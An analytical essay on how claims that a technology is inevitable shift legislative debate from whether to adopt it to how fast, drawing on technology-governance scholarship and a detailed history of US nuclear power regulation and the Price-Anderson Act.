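# How claims of inevitability change what legislators scrutinize about new technology

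## What an inevitability claim is, and how to tell that a question was dropped

A legislature considering a new technology can ask whether to allow or fund it, or it can assume the technology will arrive and ask how fast. In the hearings on the American supersonic airliner, which Congress stopped funding in 1971, members argued over whether the country should have the aircraft. In the 2017 hearings on self-driving cars, House members argued mostly over how many cars each manufacturer could put on the road, and how soon, without meeting existing safety standards.

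An inevitability claim asserts that a technology will be developed or adopted whatever lawmakers decide. Such claims often shift a debate from whether to proceed to how fast. A common version is the race argument, which holds that if we do not build a technology, a rival will, so restraint only changes who leads. Governments make inevitability claims as readily as companies do. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a comparison of the artificial intelligence (AI) strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, in which all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Such claims are sometimes right, but the word "inevitable" covers at least three separate claims, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the others.

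### Discovery, form and date

There is good evidence for the claim that somebody will make a given discovery. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Four observers found sunspots in 1611. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. Early in life, Ogburn had set down as one of his "great questions" whether great men influence the course of change independently of social forces, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*. The list suggests that great men matter less than their admirers think. Once people had the boat and the steam engine, somebody was very likely to build a steamboat.

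Ogburn acknowledged that some of the paired contributions were unequal, that several of the priority disputes were unresolved, and that the wheel very probably had only one origin. He thought a list of things invented only once would prove little against his argument, since nobody has a reason to reinvent what is already widely known. That is fair, but it also means the evidence can never show how many inventions would not have appeared if their one inventor had done something else.

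Nothing in the list bears on whether a technology will come into use in a particular form. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) describes the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s on. They bred a tougher, less tasty tomato to survive it. The machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large growers, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Somebody would probably have found a way to pick tomatoes mechanically sooner or later, but that doesn't mean a public university had to pay for this one. When lawyers for a group of farm workers sued over that use of tax money, the university treated their complaint about the form of the technology as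 a complaint about discovery itself, replying that accepting their argument would mean ending all research with any practical application.

Claims about when an invention will arrive are weaker still. Ogburn thought some inventions were inevitable, but he also asked why the airplane had not come ten years earlier. It needed a light, powerful engine, among many other things, and he concluded that nobody could describe the conditions fully enough to determine when it would be invented. He also listed hostility to innovation as a factor in how many inventions a people makes. Legislatures can therefore delay an invention by opposing it or speed it up by funding it.

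A person can therefore believe, without contradiction, that somebody will certainly build a machine and that lawmakers still have a real say over its form, uses and timing. The same goes for the race argument. Even if a rival country builds the machine, lawmakers at home still decide who may sell it in their own country, to whom, and who pays when it does harm. The rival's programme changes how much a country loses by delaying, which can be a lot for a weapon and is usually much less for a consumer product.

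### Why it matters when a question comes up

Many inevitability claims rest on technological determinism. Winner describes its naive version as the idea that technology develops solely through its own internal dynamic and then molds society to fit. An inevitability claim needs only the first half of that idea. Few scholars would defend even that half, but it survives in the familiar complaint that technology races ahead while the law struggles to catch up, which the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls the "law-lag narrative". In *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm object that governments helped create the technology they now complain has gotten away from them. Their examples include British tax breaks for AI companies and $140 million from the US National Science Foundation for seven AI research institutes. They are right that governments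 played a part, but these sums are small compared with private spending and do not show that governments could have stopped AI by withholding them. Their better point is that once everybody agrees the job is to catch up, debate turns to guardrails, and hardly anyone asks whether schools or hospitals should use the technology at all.

Winner separates the "yes or no" choice of whether to develop and adopt a technology from later choices about its features, such as the route of a power line after the utility has won permission to build it. He puts the supersonic airliner among the yes-or-no cases. He argues that a society has the most latitude when it first introduces a technology, because its choices later become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, and "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". So a legislature that begins with pace and design has skipped the yes-or-no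 question when saying no would have been easiest.

An obvious objection is that early on nobody knows enough to reject a technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, framed this as a dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young and easy to control, too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which is largely about how to escape it. Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technical options alive, prefer many small units over a few huge ones, and favour "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and undone cheaply. On this view, a legislature does not have to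 predict the harm. It can ask how hard the technology will be to reverse, which somebody can usually say something useful about from the start.

The legal scholar Edward Parson looked at about forty years of environmental and safety regulation in *Social Control of Technological Risks* and found that the extreme version of the dilemma, in which control always comes too late, is false. Even an unfamiliar factory process, for example, usually emits familiar pollutants. The harms of civil nuclear power and aviation are harder to predict, but he counts both as successes, because engineers could build in layers of redundancy and a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems. Control has gone worse where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, and where the capability is diffuse and poorly defined. Advanced AI arguably has all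 of these features. Parson's successes also concern how safely a technology runs once it is in use, and a technology can run safely even if nobody seriously asked whether to adopt it.

Collingridge assumed that a society would at least face the decision. In 1963 the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz argued in *Decisions and Nondecisions* that colleagues who measured power by who won votes were missing half of it. They called the other half "nondecision-making", which meant limiting what comes up for decision to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and political procedures. They also borrowed an older idea, the rule of anticipated reactions. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will get most of them passed but have little power over Congress. Similarly, a legislator who expects ridicule for asking whether a technology should exist may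 never ask, so nobody has to stop her. Bachrach and Baratz reserved the word "power" for cases where someone threatens a penalty. By that standard, persuading a legislator that the matter is already settled is closer to influence, which is one reason it leaves so little evidence.

Geoffrey Debnam argued in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that the concept of a nondecision confuses covert control with the general bias of a political system and does little to help empirical research. He had a point, because every legislature fails to discuss an unlimited number of things, and anyone can pick one and call it suppressed. The remedy is to count only questions that an identifiable person raised.

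### The case against early restraint

Many people think the larger mistake is to ask whether a technology should go ahead at all, or at least to let a government decide. The best-known statement of this view is Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), written at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute at George Mason University. His "permission question" is whether inventors must get approval from public officials before they develop and deploy something new, and he answers that they generally should not have to. He thinks experiments should be legal by default, people can deal with problems as they appear, and the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to restrict. He argues that basing public policy on worst-case scenarios also prevents the best ones. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, by a colleague, quotes his remark that strict precaution would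 have banned planes, trains and automobiles, all of which were dangerous at first and became safer through trial and error.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then statutes, a pattern he traces back to the printing press. He argues that the statutes tend to be bad because legislators lack the necessary knowledge, large incumbent firms shape the rules, and agencies find rules slow and costly to revise. He would rather rely on existing law, such as liability for harm, contract, and the criminal law against fraud, and let judges extend it case by case.

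This serious position is close to the reverse of an inevitability claim. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a post on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, cites the writer J. Storrs Hall's view that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. If Hall is right, governments can hold a technology back for half a century, and the spread of those three was never inevitable. A witness who tells a committee both that nothing can stop a technology and that a licensing rule would kill it has made contradictory claims. Thierer comes closest to reconciling them with "global innovation arbitrage", his term for inventors moving to countries with friendlier rules. Such moves could make one country's restrictions futile for the world as a whole, but that country could still choose what happens inside its borders.

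Thierer and Collingridge mainly disagree about the consequences of acting late. Dealing with problems as they appear works well when a product is easy to withdraw and its harms show quickly. It works badly when the harms are slow and whole industries have grown up around the product by the time anyone notices. Thierer partly allows for this, saying that his default is not absolute and that precaution may sometimes be necessary if a rigorous comparison of costs and benefits supports it in the particular case. Even under his rule, then, someone has to raise the particular case.

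### Where a legislature leaves a trace

Several scholars hold that talk of inevitability narrows what governments consider, but their evidence comes from outside legislatures. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 texts by prominent technology commentators, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that the commentators' assumptions about time leave less room for democratic intervention. Oldenburg and Papyshev read three manifestos, one from people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, one from an investor who wants it built faster, and one from critics of its present harms, and judged that each camp treats the future as fixed. That judgment fits the manifestos poorly, because the first group calls for an international halt and the critics, on the paper's own account, think people can reshape AI or refuse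 it. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of the industry, likewise describes a "common sense" that makes AI's current trajectory look inevitable. None of this shows that a lawmaker dropped a question, which would require evidence of what lawmakers did.

In the US Congress, most of the evidence comes from committees. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides which subjects get hearings and invites most of the witnesses, and that choice often matters more than the members' questions. If the witnesses are all manufacturers and the officials who fund them, the questions will mostly be about obstacles and timetables, since no witness has much reason to raise anything else. After the hearings the committee amends the bill, votes, and usually publishes a report explaining it, often with the views of members who disagree. The report is the best place to find out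 whether the committee considered a risk and why it set the risk aside. Where one small group of institutions controls an issue, as in the "policy monopoly" that political scientists describe in the early history of nuclear power, the same few people may choose the witnesses, write the report and oversee the agency.

The statute itself needs close reading. An agency that "shall" issue a safety rule by a certain date can be sued if it does not, while one that "may" issue a rule can leave the matter alone for decades. Congress also decides separately whether to provide the money, so a study it has authorized may never take place. Some studies are technology assessments, which examine a technology's likely effects and the alternatives to it for lawmakers. Parson concludes that these have rarely informed decisions in advance, and have tended to shift to related questions that were easier to handle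 or to shrink into a procedural requirement. So it matters what a study asked as well as whether it happened. Finally, a law's renewal date forces Congress to take the subject up again, so a question that lost the first time gets another hearing without anyone having to fight for one.

### What became of the question

With those records, one can check who raised any risk question, when, and what happened to it. There are four possible outcomes.

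| Outcome | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Answered | The law contains a rule on the point: a ban, a limit, a condition or an express permission. |
| Delegated | The law hands the point to a named agency or a funded study. |
| Rejected after debate | Members argued the point and declined to act, in a vote, a committee report or a floor debate that gives their reasons. |
| Dropped | A competent person put the point to the legislature, and the resulting law left it with no rule, no funded study and no responsible body. |

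A "competent person" here means someone with expert knowledge of the risk or direct responsibility for it, such as an engineer, an agency official or an insurer. The person must have put the question to the legislature in testimony, in a letter or report to a committee, or as a legislator, so a warning in a newspaper is not enough.

A rejected question and a dropped one both leave the law without a rule, and they differ only in whether the record shows an argument about the question. An amendment that loses by ten votes after an hour's debate has been rejected, even if the decision looks foolish thirty years later. If the sponsor offers the same amendment in committee, the chair moves on to the next item, and nobody returns to it, the question has been dropped. Congress may also give a safety question to an agency with a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote a technology and to regulate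 its safety. If the agency does nothing, the question still counts as delegated because somebody is answerable for the failure, but the inaction belongs in the account. If Congress orders a study, never funds it, and gives the question to nobody else, the question has been dropped. When Congress passes no law, as after the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, the questions are still pending, and the bills that members drafted show only what the drafters were prepared to leave out.

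The hardest distinction to make is between a question that a legislature dropped and one that nobody had thought of. Winner gives an example of the second. For decades designers produced buses, buildings and sidewalks that many disabled people could not use, which he attributes more to long neglect than to anyone's intention. In the 1970s a movement of disabled people pointed this out, and engineers began to redesign them. If nobody had raised the problem with a legislature before then, it said nothing because it didn't know. A legislature that heard the movement's case and then wrote a transport law that didn't mention access would have dropped the question. Hindsight makes the two cases hard to tell apart, because it is easy to assume that someone must have mentioned a harm that everyone now knows about, even when nobody did.

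A committee may drop a question because it ran out of time, quarreled over jurisdiction, or was influenced by lobbyists, or because the question was weak. Linking the drop to an inevitability claim takes more specific evidence, ideally an exchange in which someone brings up the risk and is told that the technology is coming anyway.

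## Nuclear power in the US Congress

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, when hardly anyone expected the country to need the electricity for another generation. Two years earlier, a presidential commission had warned that the world might run short of fossil fuels as early as 1975, which was a reason to develop reactors at a measured pace. Congress hurried because of the Cold War. In October 1953, Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if the Soviets won. Chet Holifield, a Democratic congressman from California, said the United States would not take second place. In December, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their fissionable material to a new agency for peaceful use, and two months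 later he asked Congress to let private industry build reactors.

Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, give a detailed account of what followed. They wrote it as staff historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work, but they are frank about the AEC's failings, so their tie to the NRC matters little. They describe Eisenhower's speech as partly propaganda, since he admitted in private that his plan would favour the United States, and partly a sincere wish to get something good out of the bomb.

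These officials argued that the country was in a race, not that Americans would get nuclear power whatever Congress did. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had made reactors and their fuel a government monopoly, so no company could own a reactor until Congress changed the law. The question of whether to build reactors was therefore open to members, but they spent most of their time on who should build them.

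### A law about ownership

Nearly all of Congress's debate over nuclear power took place in one committee. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and given it every bill on the subject. No other joint committee could write legislation and recommend it to both chambers, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Much of the AEC's work was secret, so other members had little information and usually did what the committee recommended.

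In the summer of 1953 the committee heard more than fifty people from 46 companies, organisations and agencies. All seemed to agree that atomic power mattered to the future economy, and most wanted government help with it. The committee held hearings on the bill itself in May and June 1954. George Norris, the committee's counsel, had copied the bill's licensing provisions almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, which regulated radio and telephones.

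Members and witnesses argued at length about how much power the AEC's chairman should have, whether companies could own the uranium in their reactors, and whether firms that had gained their expertise as AEC contractors should have to share their patents. The most heated dispute was over public versus private power. Some legislators, mostly Democrats, wanted the government to build reactors as it had built dams, and complained that the bill would hand a technology developed with public money to a private monopoly.

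Safety got much less attention. The licensing sections repeat the phrase "to protect the health and safety of the public", but Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of what the dangers were. The House and Senate reports assured members that wider participation need not create hazards. Eisenhower had asked for "minimum" safety regulations, and Congress left the standards to the AEC, partly because members thought an overly specific law would reflect badly on them. Deference to experts may explain this lack of discussion just as well as the race does.

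By the previous section's test, safety was a delegated question in 1954. But Congress delegated it to the AEC, which also had a duty to "encourage widespread participation" in peaceful atomic energy and was still making bombs. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that these duties proved incompatible in one agency. AEC officials took safety seriously and never promised that accidents would not happen, but they found it easier to assume that engineers would solve the safety problems than that companies would build the reactors. Commissioner Willard Libby feared in 1955 that the new technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

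The dual mandate soon produced a scandal. In January 1956 a consortium led by the Detroit Edison Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. Two months earlier, a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test that went wrong within two seconds. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, reported that it did not have enough information to say the Detroit reactor could run there without endangering the public. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, had meanwhile told a congressional committee that he would attend the groundbreaking.

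The commissioners granted a "conditional" permit in August by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily grant a permit before settling the safety questions, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC also refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the experts' report. Unions fought the permit to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1961. The finished reactor partly melted in October 1966, but nobody was hurt.

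### Why the insurers balked

At the 1954 hearings Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, warned that a reactor accident could cost more than the entire assets of the company or insurer responsible. Government reactors had never needed liability insurance, but private ones would. The committee did not take up the issue. The 1954 Act did not help with this liability, and it even required licensees to free the government from responsibility for damage caused by the fuel it leased to them. Mazuzan and Walker give two reasons for the omission. Waiting for data, which nobody had, would have delayed the bill, and the issue was not urgent because no private reactor would run for years.

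A competent person had raised the question, and Congress had dropped it. The question came up again within months because the people asking it could refuse to build nuclear plants.

In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission gave ten insurance executives security clearances to study its records. They concluded that the potential catastrophe, though remote, was worse than anything then known in industry. Their main worry was harm to people and property outside the plant. Insurers set prices from past losses, and they had no such record for reactors. They formed three pools of companies, which together offered $60 million to $65 million of coverage for each reactor. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million. The executives also insisted that strict safety standards remain a condition of licensing.

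The manufacturers and utilities said this was not enough. Hudson Searing, the president of Consolidated Edison in New York, testified in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not slow his company's reactor. A year later he said the company would build it but not load the fuel until somebody solved the problem. In March 1957 McCune told the Joint Committee that without a law General Electric would stop work on Dresden, the reactor it was building for Commonwealth Edison in Illinois, and that the whole civilian market would disappear. James Van Zandt, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, replied, "In other words, this committee has the ball and we have to carry it."

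McCune, speaking for a leading reactor builder, told Congress that the industry would stop unless lawmakers acted. This was the opposite of an inevitability claim, and it clearly raised the question of whether the industry should continue. Almost all members treated the insurers' refusal as an obstacle to remove, though they could have treated it as evidence about the risk and waited a few years for more experience with government reactors.

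### How the committee chose the cap

In January 1956 an expert panel advised the Joint Committee that it could wait two or three years and that federal insurance should be a last resort. The committee did not wait, and in March Melvin Price, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill under which the government would cover whatever private insurance did not. Sterling Cole, a New York Republican, proposed instead to limit a company's liability to twice what its plant had cost to build.

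The AEC's staff wanted the government to promise unlimited cover, and argued repeatedly that any ceiling would be arbitrary and might leave victims short. The committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, had run an insurance agency and wanted a ceiling, because he thought budget-conscious colleagues would reject "a blank check". James Ramey, the committee's staff director, had no hard evidence for a figure and suggested $500 million, halfway between zero and a billion.

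The hearings that May briefly seemed to justify the committee's figure of $500 million. Libby testified that if a reactor producing 100,000 kilowatts of heat released all its fission products, the radioactive remains of split uranium, the property damage would be between $50 million and $200 million. Anderson asked whether $500 million would then be relatively complete cover, and Libby replied only that his figures might not be upper limits. In June the AEC corrected them, explaining that Libby had been referring to heat and that a reactor's electrical output is only about a quarter of its heat output. For a plant generating 200,000 kilowatts of electricity, the worst case was $900 million. Dresden was to be exactly that size, and Consolidated Edison's plant at Indian Point was to be bigger. The committee kept its figure, and the commissioners, who wanted some law that session, chose not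 to fight over it.

The insurance bill failed that year because Democrats had tied it to a second bill, not because of concerns about accidents. The second bill, sponsored by Holifield and Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, would have had the AEC build its own reactors to catch up with Britain and the Soviet Union. When the House voted 203 to 191 to send the Gore-Holifield bill back to committee, the Democratic leaders declined to bring up the insurance bill.

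### What WASH-740 estimated

The delay gave the AEC time to commission a proper study. Anderson had asked for one in July 1956, and the staff who planned it admitted that they could offer little more than intelligent guesses on many points. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which did research for the AEC, finished the study in March 1957, just before the new hearings. The study became known by its document number, WASH-740.

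The Brookhaven team assumed a reactor generating 100,000 to 200,000 kilowatts of electricity about thirty miles from a major city, which had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly all the fission products it would ever hold. They modeled three accidents, varying the weather and the size of the escaping particles. If everything stayed inside the containment building, a gastight shell around the reactor, nobody outside would be hurt and the only public costs would come from evacuation. In the worst case, half the fission products would escape, killing up to 3,400 people, injuring up to 43,000, and causing between $500,000 and about $7 billion in property damage. Where the team was unsure, it mostly chose pessimistic values, though it added that a rare combination of conditions could cause greater harm.

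The bill provided $500 million from the government on top of $60 million from the insurers. In the $7 billion worst case, the fund would cover about eight cents of each dollar of property damage. The injured and bereaved would have to draw on the same money. If property owners got nothing, the fund would provide about $12,000 for each of the 46,400 people killed or injured.

The calculation also depended on how likely such an accident was. Some experts would not put a number on it. The few who did guessed that a large release would happen between once in 100,000 years and once in a billion years of running a reactor, and the team warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact". At the most pessimistic estimate, a hundred reactors would have one such accident every thousand years. If each killed 3,000 people, an average of three people would die a year, which gave any American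 a chance of roughly one in fifty million a year. The annual chance of dying in a car accident was about one in five thousand.

That comparison is fair for someone deciding whether to live near a reactor, but it is little help in judging whether the fund was large enough, because deaths averaging three a year would really come as 3,000 on one day. Senator Henry Jackson of Washington had already made a similar point in 1956, when Anderson asked why anyone needed the bill if accidents were so unlikely. Jackson told him that what mattered was the total damage somebody would have to pay for.

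Strauss told the committee that the study showed experts thought a major accident exceedingly unlikely. The study also supported his agency's earlier case for unlimited cover, since the team had declined to set an upper limit on the damage. But by then the commissioners had accepted the bill that capped cover.

### Holifield's dissent

Holifield was the only member of the Joint Committee who formally opposed the bill, in 1956 and again in 1957. He wrote in his 1956 dissent that voting for it meant gambling "not just with dollar liability but with hundreds of thousands of human lives". He thought that if "hardheaded" insurers would not take the risk, the public should not have to. He wanted reactors on isolated government sites until engineers knew more. In 1957 he cited WASH-740 and called the bill a subsidy.

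Holifield and Price debated the Price-Anderson bill on the House floor for two hours, while the leadership struggled to keep a quorum. Holifield offered an amendment that would have stopped the AEC from licensing any reactor that had received an adverse report from the safeguards committee. The amendment lost overwhelmingly, and the bill passed on a voice vote. Eisenhower signed it into law on 2 September 1957.

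Holifield, the sole dissenter, strongly supported building reactors and had wanted a "crash effort" by the government to win the race. He was arguing about where the plants should go and who should run them. He later changed his mind about the Act. In *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act* (1990), the historian John W. Johnson says he thinks Holifield came to believe that the industry had behaved responsibly and had gained no unfair advantage.

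Anderson was furious about the Detroit affair and added three provisions to the AEC's insurance bill. The safeguards committee became a permanent body that only Congress could abolish, its reports on reactors became public, and the AEC had to hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them to get the bill passed. Anderson meant them to build public confidence and so speed up the industry, but they also gave opponents a place to be heard.

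### The renewals

The Price-Anderson Act was set to expire after ten years, and Congress extended it two years early, in 1965. The Senate passed the extension by voice vote without debate, and the House passed it by 337 votes to 30. Holifield, now chairing the Joint Committee, spoke in favor of the extension.

Members voted without seeing the latest evidence. The AEC began revising WASH-740 in 1964. In June 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to Holifield that the calculated damage would be no smaller than in the earlier study and in some circumstances substantially greater. According to Johnson, that is all the AEC officially told the committee about the study's conclusions. The AEC never finished or published the study. *The Nation* published an article about the secrecy in October 1965, a month after the House vote. The AEC released the working papers in June 1973, after two outsiders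 wrote to it that spring.

| Year of law | Runs to | Length | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1967 | 10 years | $500 million of government cover on top of private insurance |
| 1965 | 1977 | 10 years | Total of $560 million kept |
| 1975 | 1987 | 10 years | Payments by reactor owners begin to replace the government's share |
| 1988 | 2002 | 15 years | Owners' payments raised, lifting the total to about $7 billion |
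| 2003 | End of 2003 | 17 months | Stopgap |
| 2005 | End of 2025 | 20 years | Owners' payments raised again |
| 2024 | End of 2065 | 40 years | Longest extension so far |

The expiry dates did some good. In 1966, after the first renewal, Congress stopped companies from using certain legal defences after a serious accident, as the Harvard law professor David Cavers had proposed. In 1974 members passed an extension that they could revoke if a new federal safety study found the danger of a major accident too high. President Ford refused to sign a law with that condition, so Congress waited for the final study and passed an extension without it in 1975. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978. The 1988 law raised the fund to WASH-740's $7 billion, but by then inflation had cut that sum to about a quarter of its 1957 value.

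The worst case has never happened in the United States. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to about $28 million in compensated losses, a twentieth of the 1957 fund. Johnson notes that four years after the accident, only about $2.3 million had reached people who suffered losses, while the lawyers who arranged the settlement had received more than $2.5 million. The intervals between reviews have grown, and the next expiry date is in 2065, though Congress could act sooner.

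### Which questions Congress dropped

Accident consequences are hard to classify. From 1957 the law had a rule on compensation, though it left open what would happen to claims above the cap, and Congress reserved the right to vote more money. Members had also heard the AEC's own witnesses argue for unlimited cover and had rejected it. Read literally, the test shows no question being dropped. But in 1965 most members could not have known that the AEC's own researchers now expected the worst accident to be more severe than previously estimated, so Congress had answered the question without evidence it needed.

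Holifield urged Congress to require isolated sites for reactors, but it passed the 1957 bill without doing so and left the AEC to judge each site. In 1948 the AEC's first safety committee had used a rule of thumb for distance: take the square root of a reactor's heat output in kilowatts, multiply by 0.01, and keep that many miles around it clear of people. A reactor producing 10,000 kilowatts of heat needed one mile, and one large enough to generate a million kilowatts of electricity needed about seventeen. Utilities wanted to be near their customers because transmission lines are expensive, and engineers increasingly relied on containment buildings instead of distance. The AEC judged sites case by case and issued interim criteria only in 1962. Indian Point was built on the Hudson River, some twenty-five miles north of New York City.

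Congress also delegated the problem of radioactive waste, and this case shows how little delegation can involve. Recovering plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel leaves an intensely radioactive liquid that stays dangerous for hundreds of years. By 1957 the AEC was storing more than 62 million gallons in underground tanks, most of it at Hanford, its plutonium production site in Washington State. Holifield's subcommittee on radiation held five days of hearings on waste in early 1959. One AEC official expected to have alternatives to the tanks within ten years, and the head of the research project at Oak Ridge thought disposal in salt could be worked out in two or three years. Abel Wolman, a professor of sanitary engineering, doubted that there was a final solution. Mazuzan and Walker report no witness who wanted to delay licensing until there was one.

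General Electric's manager at Hanford told the same hearings that the tanks had shown "suspicious occurrences" but had never leaked. They had leaked thousands of gallons. In 1963 a colleague of his told the Joint Committee that five of the 145 tanks had leaked, and the members did not pursue it. Public alarm had focused on a less dangerous practice, the dumping of barrels of low-level waste at sea, which most scientists thought harmless. People in Texas and New England protested against it in the summer of 1959, and within a year the AEC stopped issuing new licences for it. High-level waste drew no similar protest. The country still has no permanent repository for the used fuel from its power plants, and in 1976 California barred new plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of it.

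Emergency cooling was a newer problem. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and by the mid-1960s utilities were ordering reactors so large that, if the cooling failed, the melting fuel might break through the containment building. Safety now depended on keeping the fuel from melting at all, and therefore on emergency systems that would flood the core with water. The safeguards committee pressed this point on the AEC in 1966. Because the AEC had the authority to deal with it, Congress left the question to the agency, and for several years mostly specialists debated it. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water failed to reach the model core.

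### How the questions came back

Critics won their first large victory in court. In 1969 Congress had passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. Henry Jackson was its main sponsor in the Senate, and it did not come from the Joint Committee. The AEC applied the act as narrowly as it could. Its licensing boards considered environmental harms other than radiation only if someone raised them at the hearing. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay sued, worried chiefly about the hot water it would discharge. In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the AEC had to weigh environmental harms for itself at every important stage of a decision, whether or not anyone objected. James Schlesinger, the AEC's new chairman, decided not to appeal, and licensing nearly stopped while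 his staff rewrote the rules.

Emergency cooling became an issue again in the public hearings that Anderson had written into the 1957 Act. The AEC issued interim cooling standards in June 1971 without a hearing, and opponents began to challenge them at one plant after another. To contain the argument, the AEC held a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972 and ran well into 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that had started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cross-examined the AEC's engineers, several of whom said that they did not trust the standards. The final rule lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal casing around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. This change was modest, and the AEC was damaged more by its experts contradicting it in public.

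The best-known explanation of this turn comes from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argue that a policy monopoly lasts as long as its policy image, the mixture of fact and feeling through which the public understands an issue, stays favourable. They sorted magazine articles on nuclear power by the tone of their titles and counted congressional hearings on the subject. Favourable titles far outnumbered unfavourable ones in the 1950s, but unfavourable titles were in the majority by the end of the 1960s, about ten years before the Three Mile Island accident. Hearings became more frequent and more critical, and more committees held them.

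In their account, an issue's image and the bodies with authority over it affect each other. Opponents who keep losing before one body take the issue to another, such as a court or a different committee, that is more receptive to their description of the problem. That produces more bad publicity, which leads more bodies to take up the issue. The record of the Price-Anderson Act fits this account well. One committee handled the law in 1957, 1965 and 1975, while Johnson lists five House and Senate committees that held hearings on it in the 1980s, either directly or through subcommittees.

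Public opinion had also been shifting for other reasons. Walker and Wellock trace the change to the late 1950s, when scientists argued publicly over fallout from bomb tests and people learned how little anyone knew about small doses of radiation. The counts also cannot show that a bad image stopped utilities from building plants. Costs rose sharply in the 1970s, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, and the utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered late in the decade. They might have cancelled many of them even if press coverage had been favorable.

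Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, giving safety to the new NRC and research to another agency. Anderson had raised the idea of a separate regulator in 1956. His staff studied it and judged it premature, mainly because an agency that only regulated would have trouble hiring good engineers, but they expected the case for it to grow stronger once commercial plants were running. The idea was therefore rejected after debate, for reasons that were written down. The split still took seventeen years, the loss of the AEC's credibility, and an oil crisis that made the Nixon administration want an agency for every kind of energy. Civil aviation also had one agency that both promoted and regulated the industry, and kept that arrangement much longer.

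Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, three years after the AEC, and divided its work among several committees. In the 1980s the members most willing to criticise the industry gathered in a House subcommittee under Morris Udall of Arizona. In 1978 Austria reconsidered whether to use nuclear power at all, and its citizens voted in a referendum not to switch on a finished plant.

### Speed again

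Congress has since returned to how fast nuclear power can expand. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 passed the House by 393 votes to 13 and the Senate by 88 to 2. It cut fees for companies applying to license advanced reactors and gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 25 months to decide on some new reactors at existing nuclear sites. It also ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Its sponsors pointed out that the NRC's legal duty to protect the public had not changed. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that the real purpose was to weaken oversight.

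President Trump went further in four executive orders in May 2025, setting a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and telling the NRC to decide any application to build and operate a new reactor within eighteen months. He also revived the race argument, noting in one order that 87 percent of the reactors installed worldwide since 2017 used designs from two foreign countries, Russia and China. There is a reasonable case for the deadline, because a slow review is not necessarily careful and delay can keep more harmful coal plants running. But an agency short of time may approve a design and expect to resolve open questions later, a danger Vance described in 1956.

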